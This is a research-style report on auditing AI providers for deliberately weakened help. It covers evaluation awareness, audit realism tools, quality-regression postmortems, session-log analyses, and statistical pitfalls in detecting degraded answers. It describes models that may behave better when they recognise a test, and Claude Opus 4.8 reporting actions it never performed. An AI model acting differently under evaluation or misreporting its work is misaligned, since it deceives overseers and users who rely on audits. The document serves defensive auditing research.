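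These differences may depend partly on what the model thinks is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that a single rate of evaluation awareness is misleading, because models behave differently depending on what they think a test is for. Models that believed a prompt was testing their abilities were more likely to comply with it. An auditor's request for code is likely to trigger that belief, which would encourage full help and hide any weakening.

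To study whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers often alter its internal activity so that it treats a prompt more like a test or less like one. Many of these experiments changed how safely the model behaved. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) objects that the alteration may overlap with whatever controls refusals, in which case it could change refusals directly rather than by changing whether the model believes it is being tested.

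There are few results on the quality of ordinary work, and the clearest shows almost no effect. In *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, Chaudhary (2026) gave three older models a document warning that high scores would lead developers to remove some of their abilities. Compared with a document that encouraged good performance, a plain handwritten warning changed accuracy by less than 5 points in all 12 combinations of model and task. GPT-4o mini, for example, got 97.8% of arithmetic questions right with either document. The warning gave the models a reason to do worse, whereas auditors worry about models that do better in tests. Still, the result shows that a model can read about a test and its consequences and work much as usual.

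Ideally, an experiment would change only how test-like a question looks. Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* with 371 role-playing scenarios. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite each one seven times in a more natural style, then kept the version that a classifier based on Llama 3.3's internal activity scored as most like real use. Across six models, deceptive answers fell by an average of 25 points, and honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13, though the smallest model's results hardly changed.

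But the rewriting changed more than the style. In one original scenario, the model plays an employee who wants to spread rumours about a colleague called Emily, and has to reply when someone asks about her. In the rewritten version, a user competing with Emily for promotion asks the model what to say. This change in role could explain much of the drop in deception, because a model playing a liar is supposed to lie, while one asked for advice can refuse. The rewriting also did little to disguise the tests, raising the share of scenarios that the classifier took for real use only from 14.8% to 26.4%.

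Some audits have found large gaps even in formats that look like tests. Poole-Dayan and colleagues recorded the 25-point drop in Claude's accuracy for less educated Iranian users on multiple-choice science questions, the format that aroused most suspicion in Donnelly's model. The study used a 2024 version of Claude, which may have been worse at spotting tests than current models, but any awareness it had didn't hide the gap. A gap in a recognisable test is therefore still evidence that the detail matters, while the absence of a gap is much harder to interpret.

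### Simple prompts can miss a gap without anyone recognising them

When a hiring audit finds no racial gap, the result is hard to interpret. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) sent more than 24,000 paired applications to each of 14 models. OpenAI's 2023 model favoured white applicants by 2.12 points, its 2024 model favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and its 2026 model showed no significant difference. OpenAI may have made its models fairer, or newer models may be better at recognising this kind of test. The prompts may also have been too simple to bring out a bias that appears in real use.

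Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, provide evidence that the simplicity of a prompt matters. They asked models to screen CVs that differed only in signs of the applicant's race or gender, and told them in every prompt not to discriminate. With simple prompts, four open-weight models showed racial differences of no more than about 2 points in interview rates. They then added a real company's name, location and culture, taken from its careers page. With details from Meta's page, the difference for Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed differences of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no. The bias consistently favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

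The effect depended on combinations of prompt instructions that an auditor would struggle to predict. Asking the three commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the bias, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For 63 CVs, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's race or gender changed, but its explanations never mentioned either.

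The models may have behaved well on the simple prompts because they recognised them as tests, but Karvonen and Marks's main experiments didn't measure recognition. The extra details may instead have changed the decision itself. For example, a demanding employer makes more applicants borderline, so a small preference can change the result. The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity was causing the bias, but they ruled this out because the bias persisted after they removed those phrases.

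The models may have been fair in the less realistic prompts because they recognised a test, or because those prompts lacked realism. If recognition was the only reason, announcing a test in the realistic prompts should reduce the bias. If the bias stayed the same, recognition would be an unlikely explanation. The prompts already told the models not to discriminate, so the announcement would add less as a reminder than it did in the giraffe task.

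Both explanations lead to much the same practical advice for auditors, which is to add the kind of detail that real requests contain. But they leave different doubts if the audit still finds nothing. If the problem is recognition, the model may have identified the more realistic prompts as tests too. If the problem is missing realism, weakened help may depend on a combination of details that the audit didn't include, so even a model with no concept of testing could pass by luck.

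### Making audits more realistic

Replaying real conversations is the simplest remedy, because users wrote the requests. The detector that caught nearly every traditional test flagged replays about as often as real traffic. But those replays left the users' messages unchanged, and nobody has published a recognition rate for replays in which an auditor edited one detail.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways to make the invented conversations in Anthropic's Petri more realistic. In Petri, one model, the auditor, plays the user and the surrounding software for the model under test. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts its next message, and a copy of the model under test explains what looks artificial about it. The auditor revises the draft, and the copy chooses the version that looks more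 like real use. In the paper's main setting, each of four drafts goes through this process twice, and the best of the four becomes the next message.

The other improvement, DISH, runs the tested model inside a real coding product, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, with the system prompt and tools it would have in normal use. To measure realism, the researchers showed the tested model an audit and a real conversation side by side and counted how often it ranked the audit as more realistic. A score of 50% would mean the model could not tell them apart.

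| Model under test | All scenarios: plain Petri | With critique refinement | Coding scenarios: plain Petri | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods helped, and combining them in coding scenarios worked better than using either alone, but every score is far below 50%. The comparison is a harsh test, because a model handling a customer's request has no second conversation to compare it with. Many of Petri's scenarios also involve dramatic wrongdoing, which is suspicious however realistic the auditor makes it. The institute's near-chance results for everyday coding tasks are probably a better guide to what a paired audit could achieve.

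For about the cost of 30 turns with critique refinement, plain Petri could run for 235. Refinement also tends to pull a test away from its purpose, because the most natural next message is often not the one the auditor needs. This was worst with GPT-5.5, whose critiques reflected the test's purpose only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8.

When building a matched pair, it would be safer for the auditor to refine one conversation and then copy it, changing only the chosen detail. If the auditor refined each half separately, the two would differ in far more than that detail.

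More realistic tests can reveal different faults. With critique refinement, Opus 4.8 reported actions it had not performed during long tasks more often than in the plain version, a fault that an auditor of weakened help would want to catch. Ahlqvist and colleagues attribute this partly to the longer scenarios, which gave the model more chances to make such errors. The result therefore doesn't show that the model behaved better in the plain version because it recognised a test.

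### An experiment that would settle the question

The missing experiment would independently vary how detailed the prompt is and how much it looks like a test. It needs a model with an already confirmed gap in the quality of its help, because otherwise there is no gap for the model to hide. The gap should also have arisen in ordinary training. If researchers built a model to give worse help whenever a certain word appeared, it would probably do so in tests as well, and the experiment would reveal nothing about models that behave differently when a prompt looks like a test.

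The auditor would take opening messages from real users and copy each one with a single detail changed. The auditor would then rewrite both versions as test questions, with numbered requirements and a file name for the answer, while keeping the task the same. This would give four groups of prompts, natural and test-like, each with and without the change. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) has already rewritten real users' prompts as test questions to separate the effect of a prompt's format from the effect of its origin.

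The auditor would ask separate copies of the model to label which prompts looked like tests, which would give a recognition rate for each group. Blind graders would score the answers for correctness and completeness, and would have to avoid rewarding length or cautious wording. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) also separates these from real improvements when it compares test and real-world framing. Clearer instructions might improve the answers to test-like prompts, but that should affect both halves of a pair about equally and so cancel out.

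If the gap were the same for natural and test-like prompts, even though the model recognised far more of the test-like ones, recognition would not be hiding weakened help in that model. If the gap shrank as recognition rose, the objection to synthetic probes would be right, at least for that model and that kind of task. Adding natural prompts that announce a test would help to show whether awareness or format caused the change.

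If the gap is 8.2 points to begin with, the auditor would need about 770 answers in each of the four groups to detect that it had disappeared in the test-like format. Detecting that it had halved would take about 3,200 answers per group, or nearly 13,000 in total. CrowdStrike collected more than twice that many from each model it tested.

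## Can records of real use show that help was weakened?

Suppose Maria, the invented engineer who asked for faster code, had not noticed that Claude's version was slow. The code runs and passes its tests, so she thanks Claude and adds it to her company's software. Her conversation looks like a success, just as it would if Claude had done its best. Nobody could tell the difference from the record alone, because it doesn't include the better answer Claude could have given.

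Published measures of success share this weakness. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) had GPT-5 read coding transcripts and leave out failed tasks, meaning those where the user explicitly disapproved of the work. An answer whose weakness nobody noticed would have counted as time saved. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) applied two stricter standards to about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, but Maria's session would meet both. For "judged success", a model read the transcript and decided whether the user had achieved their goal. "Verified success" also required hard evidence, such as passing tests, a saved change to the codebase or the user's explicit confirmation.

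Most sessions don't offer even that much evidence. People in software-related jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions. Users the model rated as novices reached it in 15%, although the model rated 77% of their sessions as at least partly successful. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers are hard to validate, partly because the sessions may be too long and complex for human reviewers to label reliably.

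### Signals of weakened help

An auditor can look for indirect signs, but each has innocent causes and each would miss some weakened answers.

| Signal | Innocent causes | Weakening it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Low rating from a judge model | Hard tasks, or a question that invites fault-finding | Plausible answers with no visible flaw |
| Code that fails | Ordinary bugs | Code that works but is slow or insecure |
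| Repeated requests | A vague first request, or a change of mind | Cases where the user gives up or accepts the answer |
| Complaints | Bad luck, or raised expectations | Cases where the user cannot tell good work from mediocre |
| Process measures, such as files read before an edit | A new model, or a different kind of work | Weakening that leaves the model's working habits unchanged |

In automated pipelines, where one AI task feeds the next, there may be nobody to complain or repeat a request. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a user who says that drops in quality there go unnoticed until three tasks later. People also differ in how much feedback they give. In Anthropic's study, managers had slightly higher verified success than software engineers, perhaps because they are more likely to tell Claude when they get what they asked for.

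Users also complain when nothing has changed. Someone whose first few attempts with a new model go well by chance may mistake later, ordinary failures for a decline. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" in 2023 and OpenAI denied making significant changes.

Process measures describe how the assistant worked, such as how many files it read. Ordinary software can count them, so they don't depend on a judge model or an alert user. But they don't measure quality, because an assistant that reads fewer files may just have become more efficient.

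Nobody appears to have published error rates for any of these signals on deliberately weakened answers. The closest evidence comes from two episodes in which Anthropic unintentionally made Claude worse.

### Three bugs in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives unusually exact figures for the first episode. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread requests across servers made the error more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users kept getting poor help while others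 noticed nothing.

The other two bugs appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The second sometimes made the model discard the most probable next word. The second bug depended on details such as whether engineers had switched on debugging tools, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

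Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. Users began complaining in early August, but the company could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation and did not open an investigation until late in the month. When complaints spiked on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change. They fixed the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the error began.

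The initial rate of 0.8% was about 27 times the 0.03% that Anthropic later estimated for Fable 5's silent safeguard. If complaints looked like normal variation for weeks at 0.8%, they are unlikely to reveal weakening at 0.03%. The comparison is rough because Anthropic did not say how much worse the misrouted answers were.

After users found a problem, one of Anthropic's remedies was to improve its tests by continuously running quality evaluations, a kind of synthetic probe, on the systems that serve customers.

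### Three product changes in March and April 2026

The second episode affected Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three overlapping changes.

| Period | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
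| 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| 16 to 20 April | A new instruction in the system prompt limited the length of Claude's messages | Scores fell by 3% on one evaluation |

Only the deletion bug was strictly an accident. Anthropic chose the other two changes and misjudged how much they would reduce quality. It announced the lower effort setting in a pop-up, but *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that many users thought the company had not drawn enough attention to it.

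Neither evaluations nor internal use reproduced the problems at first. The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Finding its cause took over a week. The length limit passed several weeks of testing before a broader set of evaluations revealed the 3% drop. If that means the success rate fell from 80% to 77%, detecting it would take about 2,900 answers from each version, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for paired prompts.

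Outside auditors would have had trouble too. The changes did not affect the API, so auditors sending test prompts through it would have found nothing. Auditors typing prompts into a fresh Claude Code session would have missed the deletion bug, because it appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. Real users leave sessions open over lunch, but few auditors would think to test for that. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples enabled it to find and fix the problems.

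It is unclear whether a judge model reading conversations would have detected the problem sooner. Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, a period that includes the affected weeks, reports that success rates rose overall. It gives no monthly rates, so a temporary dip could be hidden in the trend.

### The analysis of 6,852 session files

In early April 2026, before Anthropic had explained the decline, an outside analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files attracted wide attention. Claude Code saves a file on the user's computer for each session, including every tool call the model makes to read a file, edit one or run a command. The analysis covered 234,760 tool calls.

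Press coverage credits the report to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* says she posted it on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as the user stellaraccident. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* adds that Laurenzo had linked to this account on LinkedIn. But another account, benvanik (2026), posted a copy of the full text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, with a note that Claude had produced it from the account holder's data. The text ends with a statement by Claude Opus 4.6 that it wrote the report, and thanks "Ben" for building the tools behind it. On the forum Hacker News, a user called noxa also claimed authorship and linked to a file on the benvanik account. Most likely, Ben Vanik supplied the logs, Claude analysed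 them and wrote the text, and Laurenzo published it.

The main finding was that Claude had stopped looking at code before changing it.

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections, such as "oh wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
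| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The report also describes a script that caught Claude stopping early, asking needless permission or disowning errors. It fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before that date. That contrast is weak evidence, because the user wrote each of the script's phrases in response to a specific incident.

The proposed cause was that Claude was reasoning less. The text of its reasoning disappeared from the session files in early March, but each block of reasoning still had an encrypted signature. In 7,146 blocks where both were available, signature length and text length had a correlation of 0.971. Estimates based on the signatures suggested that the typical block had shrunk from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February. The report argued that removing the text then hid this reduction from users.

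Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny that hiding the text changed only the display, not how much Claude reasoned. He named two other changes that could have reduced Claude's reasoning. Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason, on 9 February, and lowered the default effort in early March.

Cherny then read five transcripts that another user had submitted. The user had set effort to high throughout, so the default setting could not explain the problem. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it made up details, such as a software version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some turns, and suggested turning it off. The user tried this and reported similarly poor results, though someone else said that turning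 it off helped a great deal.

Anthropic later gave three causes, and adaptive thinking was not among them. InfoQ says that the symptoms in the session files closely match those causes, but the timing fits poorly. Files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first confirmed cause. noxa also said he was using maximum effort with adaptive thinking off. If so, neither adaptive thinking nor the lower default effort should have affected him.

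Part of the fall may have nothing to do with quality. The early period contained only about 1,160 edits, compared with roughly 14,900 in the last one, and most of the January logs were missing. The ratio was already unstable, dropping from 21.8 in the first week to 6.3 in the second. The user also ran one to three sessions at a time in February but between five and more than ten in March, across many more projects. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February, so the early figures may partly reflect an older model that behaved differently.

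The analysis shows that users can detect a change by making simple counts from their own logs, before a company confirms a problem. Finding the cause is much harder. The measures pointed to a real problem in March, but they could not distinguish changes in Anthropic's software from changes in the user's work. The report also treated a change in the display as evidence of a change in the reasoning.

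Providers also control what these logs contain. McCanna (2026), in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, looked for Claude's reasoning in his session files and found only a 600-character signature, and Anthropic holds the key to it. According to noxa, Claude Code deletes session files after 20 days unless the user changes a setting, so anyone who waits for a problem before saving their logs may have no earlier ones for comparison. Analyzing the logs is getting easier. SyFI's *TraceLab*, a University of Washington tool, processes Claude Code or Codex session files in the user's browser without uploading them.

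### How far accidents resemble deliberate weakening

Deliberate weakening would probably draw fewer complaints than these accidents did. The accidents affected a broad range of requests, and some produced obvious errors, such as Thai characters in an English answer. A provider that weakens help on purpose can target a small group of requests and check that the answers still look competent. It also has no reason to investigate complaints about a decline it caused or to publish the cause, whereas Anthropic wanted to fix its bugs and still took weeks.

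In one respect, targeted weakening should be easier to find than the accidents were. The accidents were intermittent and affected different users on different schedules, so together they looked like random variation. A safeguard aimed at requests about training language models would affect the same kind of request every day, so an auditor could compare that topic with others and collect evidence for as long as the safeguard ran.

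The two episodes are therefore reasonable evidence of how little complaints and general evaluations can detect, but weaker evidence about comparisons between topics or groups of users, which Anthropic does not describe using in either investigation.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a judge model reads 100,000 answers to find deliberately weakened ones, and that it flags 90% of weakened answers and 1% of ordinary ones. At the rate Anthropic estimated for Fable 5, about 30 of the answers are weakened. The judge flags 27 of those and about 1,000 ordinary answers, so 2.6% of its flags are correct.

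In general, if b is the base rate, s is the share of weakened answers that the judge catches and f is its false-alarm rate,

share of flags that are right = bs / [bs + (1 − b)f]

The same judge would have been far more useful during the routing error, because there were more affected answers to find. The table assumes that the judge recognises misrouted answers just as well.

| Weakened answers per 100,000 | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
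|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (Fable 5's silent safeguard) | 27 | 1,000 | 2.6% |
| 800 (routing error in early August 2025) | 720 | 992 | 42% |
| 16,000 (its worst hour) | 14,400 | 840 | 94% |

When weakening is rare, catching more cases hardly improves the share of a judge's flags that are right. Even if the judge caught all 30 cases, only 2.9% of its flags would be right. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more. A rate of 0.1% would raise the share to 21%, and a rate of 0.01% would raise it to 73%.

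The assumed 1% false-positive rate is probably optimistic. Shao and colleagues found some kind of friction in about half of Claude conversations, so a judge would have to distinguish deliberate weakening from a lot of ordinary friction. If it wrongly flagged 20% of ordinary answers, about one flag in 740 would be correct.

### Comparing groups

An auditor can use flags even if some of them are wrong, because false alarms should occur at about the same rate in similar groups. A group with many more flags than the others is worth investigating even when nobody can say which of its flags are correct.

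Anthropic expected the Fable 5 safeguard to affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Suppose the 100,000 answers come from 1,000 organisations that received 100 each, and all 30 weakened answers went to one of them. The judge would flag about 28 of that organisation's answers and an average of one at each of the others. If false alarms were random, the chance that any of the other 999 organisations had eight or more flagged answers would be about 1%. Within the affected organisation, the same judge would be right about 97% of the answers it flagged.

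False alarms are not random, however, and would be more common at an organisation whose questions are unusually hard or whose subject the judge misclassifies, as Anthropic's classifiers did with Dungeons & Dragons. The auditor should therefore compare organisations that do similar work, or the same organisation before and after a product change.

Grouping answers by server would also have helped detect the routing error. Suppose that a third of ordinary answers fail, roughly in line with Claude's own ratings of its success, and that misrouted answers fail 10 percentage points more often. Detecting the rise in the overall failure rate would take about 14,000 answers from the worst hour and as many from a normal one. In early August, when the error affected 0.8% of requests, it would have taken about 5.4 million answers in each group. Comparing misrouted answers with correctly routed ones would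 have taken about 370 of each. Only Anthropic could have made that comparison, because only it knew which server had produced each answer.

### Following up flags with probes

An auditor can test a suspicious answer by sending the same request again. For each of the 1,027 flagged answers, a provider could generate 20 new answers with a suspected safeguard switched on and 20 with it off, then have graders compare them without knowing which are which. This would take about 41,000 new answers, compared with four million for all 100,000 requests.

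If this follow-up confirmed 80% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms, about 22 real cases and 50 false ones would remain, so 30% of the remaining flags would be correct. Repeating the test on those flags with fresh answers would leave about 17 real cases and two or three false ones. The second round helps this much only if the first round's errors were due to chance. A grader that always prefers longer answers, for example, would repeat its errors in the second round.

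Users combined the two methods on a smaller scale in June 2026. In *GPT-5.5 Codex reasoning-token clustering*, vguptaa45 examined records from OpenAI's coding agent and found that GPT-5.5's reasoning stopped suspiciously often at exactly 516 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens* (2026) reports 3,363 such cases among 390,195 responses from several models.

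Another developer ran one hard problem ten times to test whether shorter reasoning gave worse answers, which the counts alone could not show. Four runs stopped at 516 tokens and gave wrong answers, while six continued for 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and gave right ones. If reasoning length were unrelated to success, there would be a 1 in 210 chance that the four failures were the four short runs. This is good evidence of a link for that problem, but it doesn't show how many other problems are affected. OpenAI had given no official explanation by 9 July, and vguptaa45 did not claim to have proved that the company was cutting the reasoning short.

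### A test with planted weakening

Researchers could measure a judge's error rates by planting weakened answers among ordinary ones. They would take real requests from users who had agreed to the research and generate a normal answer to each. For some requests, they would also generate weakened answers with the three methods Anthropic named for Fable 5: a hidden instruction, a steering vector and a fine-tuned version of the model. Before testing the judge, they would use blind graders, and tests of the code where possible, to confirm that each planted answer was worse and measure by how much. They would need mild cases as well as severe ones, because a judge that catches broken code may miss code that is merely slow.

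The judge would then read the mixture without knowing how many answers were weakened. It should not see a normal and a weakened answer to the same request, since an auditor with real records never has both. Weakened answers can be far more common in the test than in real traffic, because the researchers can measure s and f separately and put any base rate into the formula afterwards. With 400 weakened answers, they could estimate a catch rate near 90% to within about 3 points. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate was below 0.01%, they would need about 30,000 ordinary answers with no false alarms. Those should include plenty of answers that are poor by accident, which are the hardest to tell from deliberately weakened ones.

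A second stage would test comparisons between groups. The researchers would weaken answers on one topic without telling the analysts which one, then check whether the analysts could identify it from the judge's ratings or from process measures. In some trials they should weaken nothing, to see how often the analysts report a problem that does not exist.

This design can't measure complaints or repeated requests, because users never saw the answers planted in their old conversations. To measure those, researchers would need volunteers who agree in advance that some of their help may be weakened. Anthropic may already have suitable data from August 2025, when it counted the misrouted requests. If it still holds those conversations, it could check whether people complained or tried again more often after a misrouted request than after a correctly routed one from the same hour.

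## Who is missing from the records, and what caused a difference

Comparing groups of users is the most promising way to find weakened help in conversation records. It works only if the records include the affected users and if differences in the help each group received come from the weakening rather than from different requests.

### Conversations that published studies leave out

The main sample in OpenAI's Deployment Simulation included only ChatGPT conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also left out several kinds of traffic, such as conversations with attached files, which their software could not yet process. They acknowledge that their rates best represent this filtered traffic.

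Anthropic's studies have similar gaps. Tamkin and colleagues excluded business customers from Clio's published results because they wanted to study how individuals use Claude. In 2026, Anthropic kept this restriction in its pilot with outside researchers.

| Traffic | Deployment Simulation (2026) | Clio (2024) | Outside research pilot (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer accounts | Users who allow model improvement | Free and Pro | Free, Pro and Max |
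| Business accounts | Enterprise left out | Team and Enterprise left out | Team and Enterprise left out |
| API | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Coding agents | Codex left out, except in a separate test on staff sessions | Not part of the sample | Claude Code, from consumers who opted in |
| Also left out | Temporary chats, employees, conversations with attachments | Customers whose agreements bar Anthropic from keeping their data | |

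These exclusions could remove the people whose help a provider weakens. Anthropic aimed its silent Fable 5 safeguard at the development of advanced language models. Engineers who do that work for a company probably use the API or a business account. If all of them did, a study of consumer conversations would contain none of the weakened answers, however large its sample. Leaving out attachments could have a similar effect, since engineers may well upload their code.

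Some studies do cover the API. In the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sampled traffic from both the API and the Claude website, and found that programming was moving from the website to the API. Since August 2025, the share of computer and mathematical tasks had fallen by 18% on the website and risen by 14% in the API. A study of the website alone therefore misses more of this work than it would have in August 2025.

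The provider may also hold records that it leaves out of published studies. For example, Anthropic's safety team runs Clio on some API traffic. Even those runs leave out customers with zero-retention agreements. Fable 5 should have been an exception because, as thezvi notes, customers had to accept 30-day retention to use it.

An auditor can't correct for an entirely missing group by giving more weight to the users who remain. Suppose a study omits 30% of traffic and finds no weakened answers in the rest. The overall rate could still be anything from zero to 30%. The upper end is a thousand times Anthropic's estimate for Fable 5.

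### Users who leave and users who complain

People who get poor answers may stop using the assistant and so be missing from later records. The March Economic Index compares long-standing users with newer ones, and Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot observe people who signed up a year ago and have since left.

When users leave because of weakened help, the overall success rate can even rise. Suppose 1,000 engineers each send one request a week. Half send easy tasks, which succeed 90% of the time, and half send hard tasks, which succeed 50% of the time, so the overall success rate is 70%. The provider then weakens its help with hard tasks so that only 20% of them succeed, and the overall rate falls to 55%. If 400 of the 500 engineers with hard tasks then stop using the assistant, the success rate among the remaining 600 is about 78%, which is higher than before the provider weakened its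 help.

A provider can guard against this by choosing a group of users at the start and counting how many leave. An outsider with a fresh sample of conversations each month would see only the rise to 78%.

Feedback has the opposite bias, because users are more likely to rate an answer when something has gone wrong. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed system whose ratings suggested a quality of 34% when the true figure was 83%. If those figures are shares of good answers, users must have been about 9.5 times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one.

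This bias matters little when comparing two groups that are equally inclined to complain. If one group complains more, it will seem to get worse help. The paper builds on post-stratification, a standard correction that estimates quality separately for each type of interaction, then averages the results according to how common each type really is. In its basic form, the method corrects for some types of interaction attracting more ratings than others, but not for unhappy users rating more often within a type.

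Feedback is still worth collecting, because it can reveal problems that a model reading the conversation would miss. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, compared answers that models revised with and without user feedback. The feedback helped the models fix more of the problems it described. But when a model fixed a problem only because of the feedback, model judges often preferred the answer that still had the problem. An auditor can therefore use complaints to decide where to look, but should not treat the share of complaints as the share of bad answers.

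### Why raw comparisons mislead

Even when both groups are fully represented, they may ask for different things. In the January edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. A group with longer tasks will therefore have a lower success rate even if nobody has weakened its help.

In the first invented example, the assistant treats both groups alike, succeeding on 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. But group A mostly sends hard tasks, and group B mostly sends easy ones.

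| No weakening | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 of 100 (90%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 290 of 500 (58%) |
| Group B | 360 of 400 (90%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 410 of 500 (82%) |

Group A appears to be 24 points worse off, three times the gap CrowdStrike reported for DeepSeek-R1, even though the help it receives is just as good.

In the second example, the provider weakens group A's help, which cuts the group's success rate by 10 points on both kinds of task. This time group A sends mostly easy tasks.

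| Group A weakened | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 320 of 400 (80%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 360 of 500 (72%) |
| Group B | 90 of 100 (90%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 290 of 500 (58%) |

Group A does worse on both easy and hard tasks, yet looks 14 points better overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. An auditor who saw only the last column would suspect the provider of weakening help for the wrong group.

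### Matching similar requests

The simplest remedy is to compare like with like. The auditor works out each group's success rate for each type of task, then averages those rates using the same mix of tasks for both groups:

adjusted rate = (share of easy tasks × success rate on easy tasks) + (share of hard tasks × success rate on hard tasks)

With a mix of half easy and half hard tasks, both groups in the first example have an adjusted rate of 70%. In the second, the adjusted rates are 60% for group A and 70% for group B, and the 10-point difference matches the true effect.

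The method assumes that the requests within each type are equally difficult for both groups. Real conversations are not labelled as easy or hard, so the auditor has to use a model to judge difficulty or compare requests within narrow topics. One group's requests may still be harder in ways that neither approach detects.

Anthropic's comparison of long-standing and newer users shows how much the choice of adjustments can change a measured gap. In the raw data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The gap shrank to about 3 points when Anthropic compared users within the same narrow tasks, such as corporate financial analysis, and rose to about 4 when the researchers also adjusted for the model, the country and the type of use. Part of the remaining gap might exist because people for whom Claude worked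 badly stopped using it. A 4-point gap between two groups of customers after similar adjustments would give an auditor a reason to investigate, but it would not be evidence of deliberate weakening.

Adjusting for the wrong things can also hide weakening. A user who gets a weak answer may need several more messages to finish the task. If the auditor matches long conversations only with other long ones, the comparison leaves out some of the harm. Matching on what the user wrote before the first answer is safer.

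Matching is impossible if the provider weakens its answers to every request of a certain type, because there are no full-strength answers to similar requests. The provider could instead compare requests that its classifier only just flagged with requests that it only just let through. This assumes the two sets are otherwise alike, and it measures the effect only on borderline requests.

Replaying each request with and without the suspected component avoids these difficulties, since the request stays the same.

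### Staggered rollouts and unaffected groups

A provider can also learn the effect of a change by introducing it to some users before others. If it chooses the first users at random, the two groups should send equally hard requests on average, even if no one can measure difficulty. Both groups use the product during the same weeks, so a busy period or a school holiday affects them equally.

Comparing customers who received a change with those who didn't works only if the customers were chosen at random. Those who volunteer for early access may be more skilled or have harder problems. People may also switch versions or leave before the comparison ends. An outsider usually can't run such a comparison, because only the provider knows who received the change and when.

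Without a random rollout, an auditor can compare the affected group before and after a change, and subtract the change over the same period in a group that was not affected:

estimated effect = (affected group after − affected group before) − (unaffected group after − unaffected group before)

Suppose success on requests about training language models falls from 60% to 50% after an update, while success on requests about weather simulations falls from 62% to 59%. The estimated effect is −10 − (−3), or −7 percentage points. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the update. The auditor can check whether the two groups moved together in earlier months, though they might still have diverged later for another reason.

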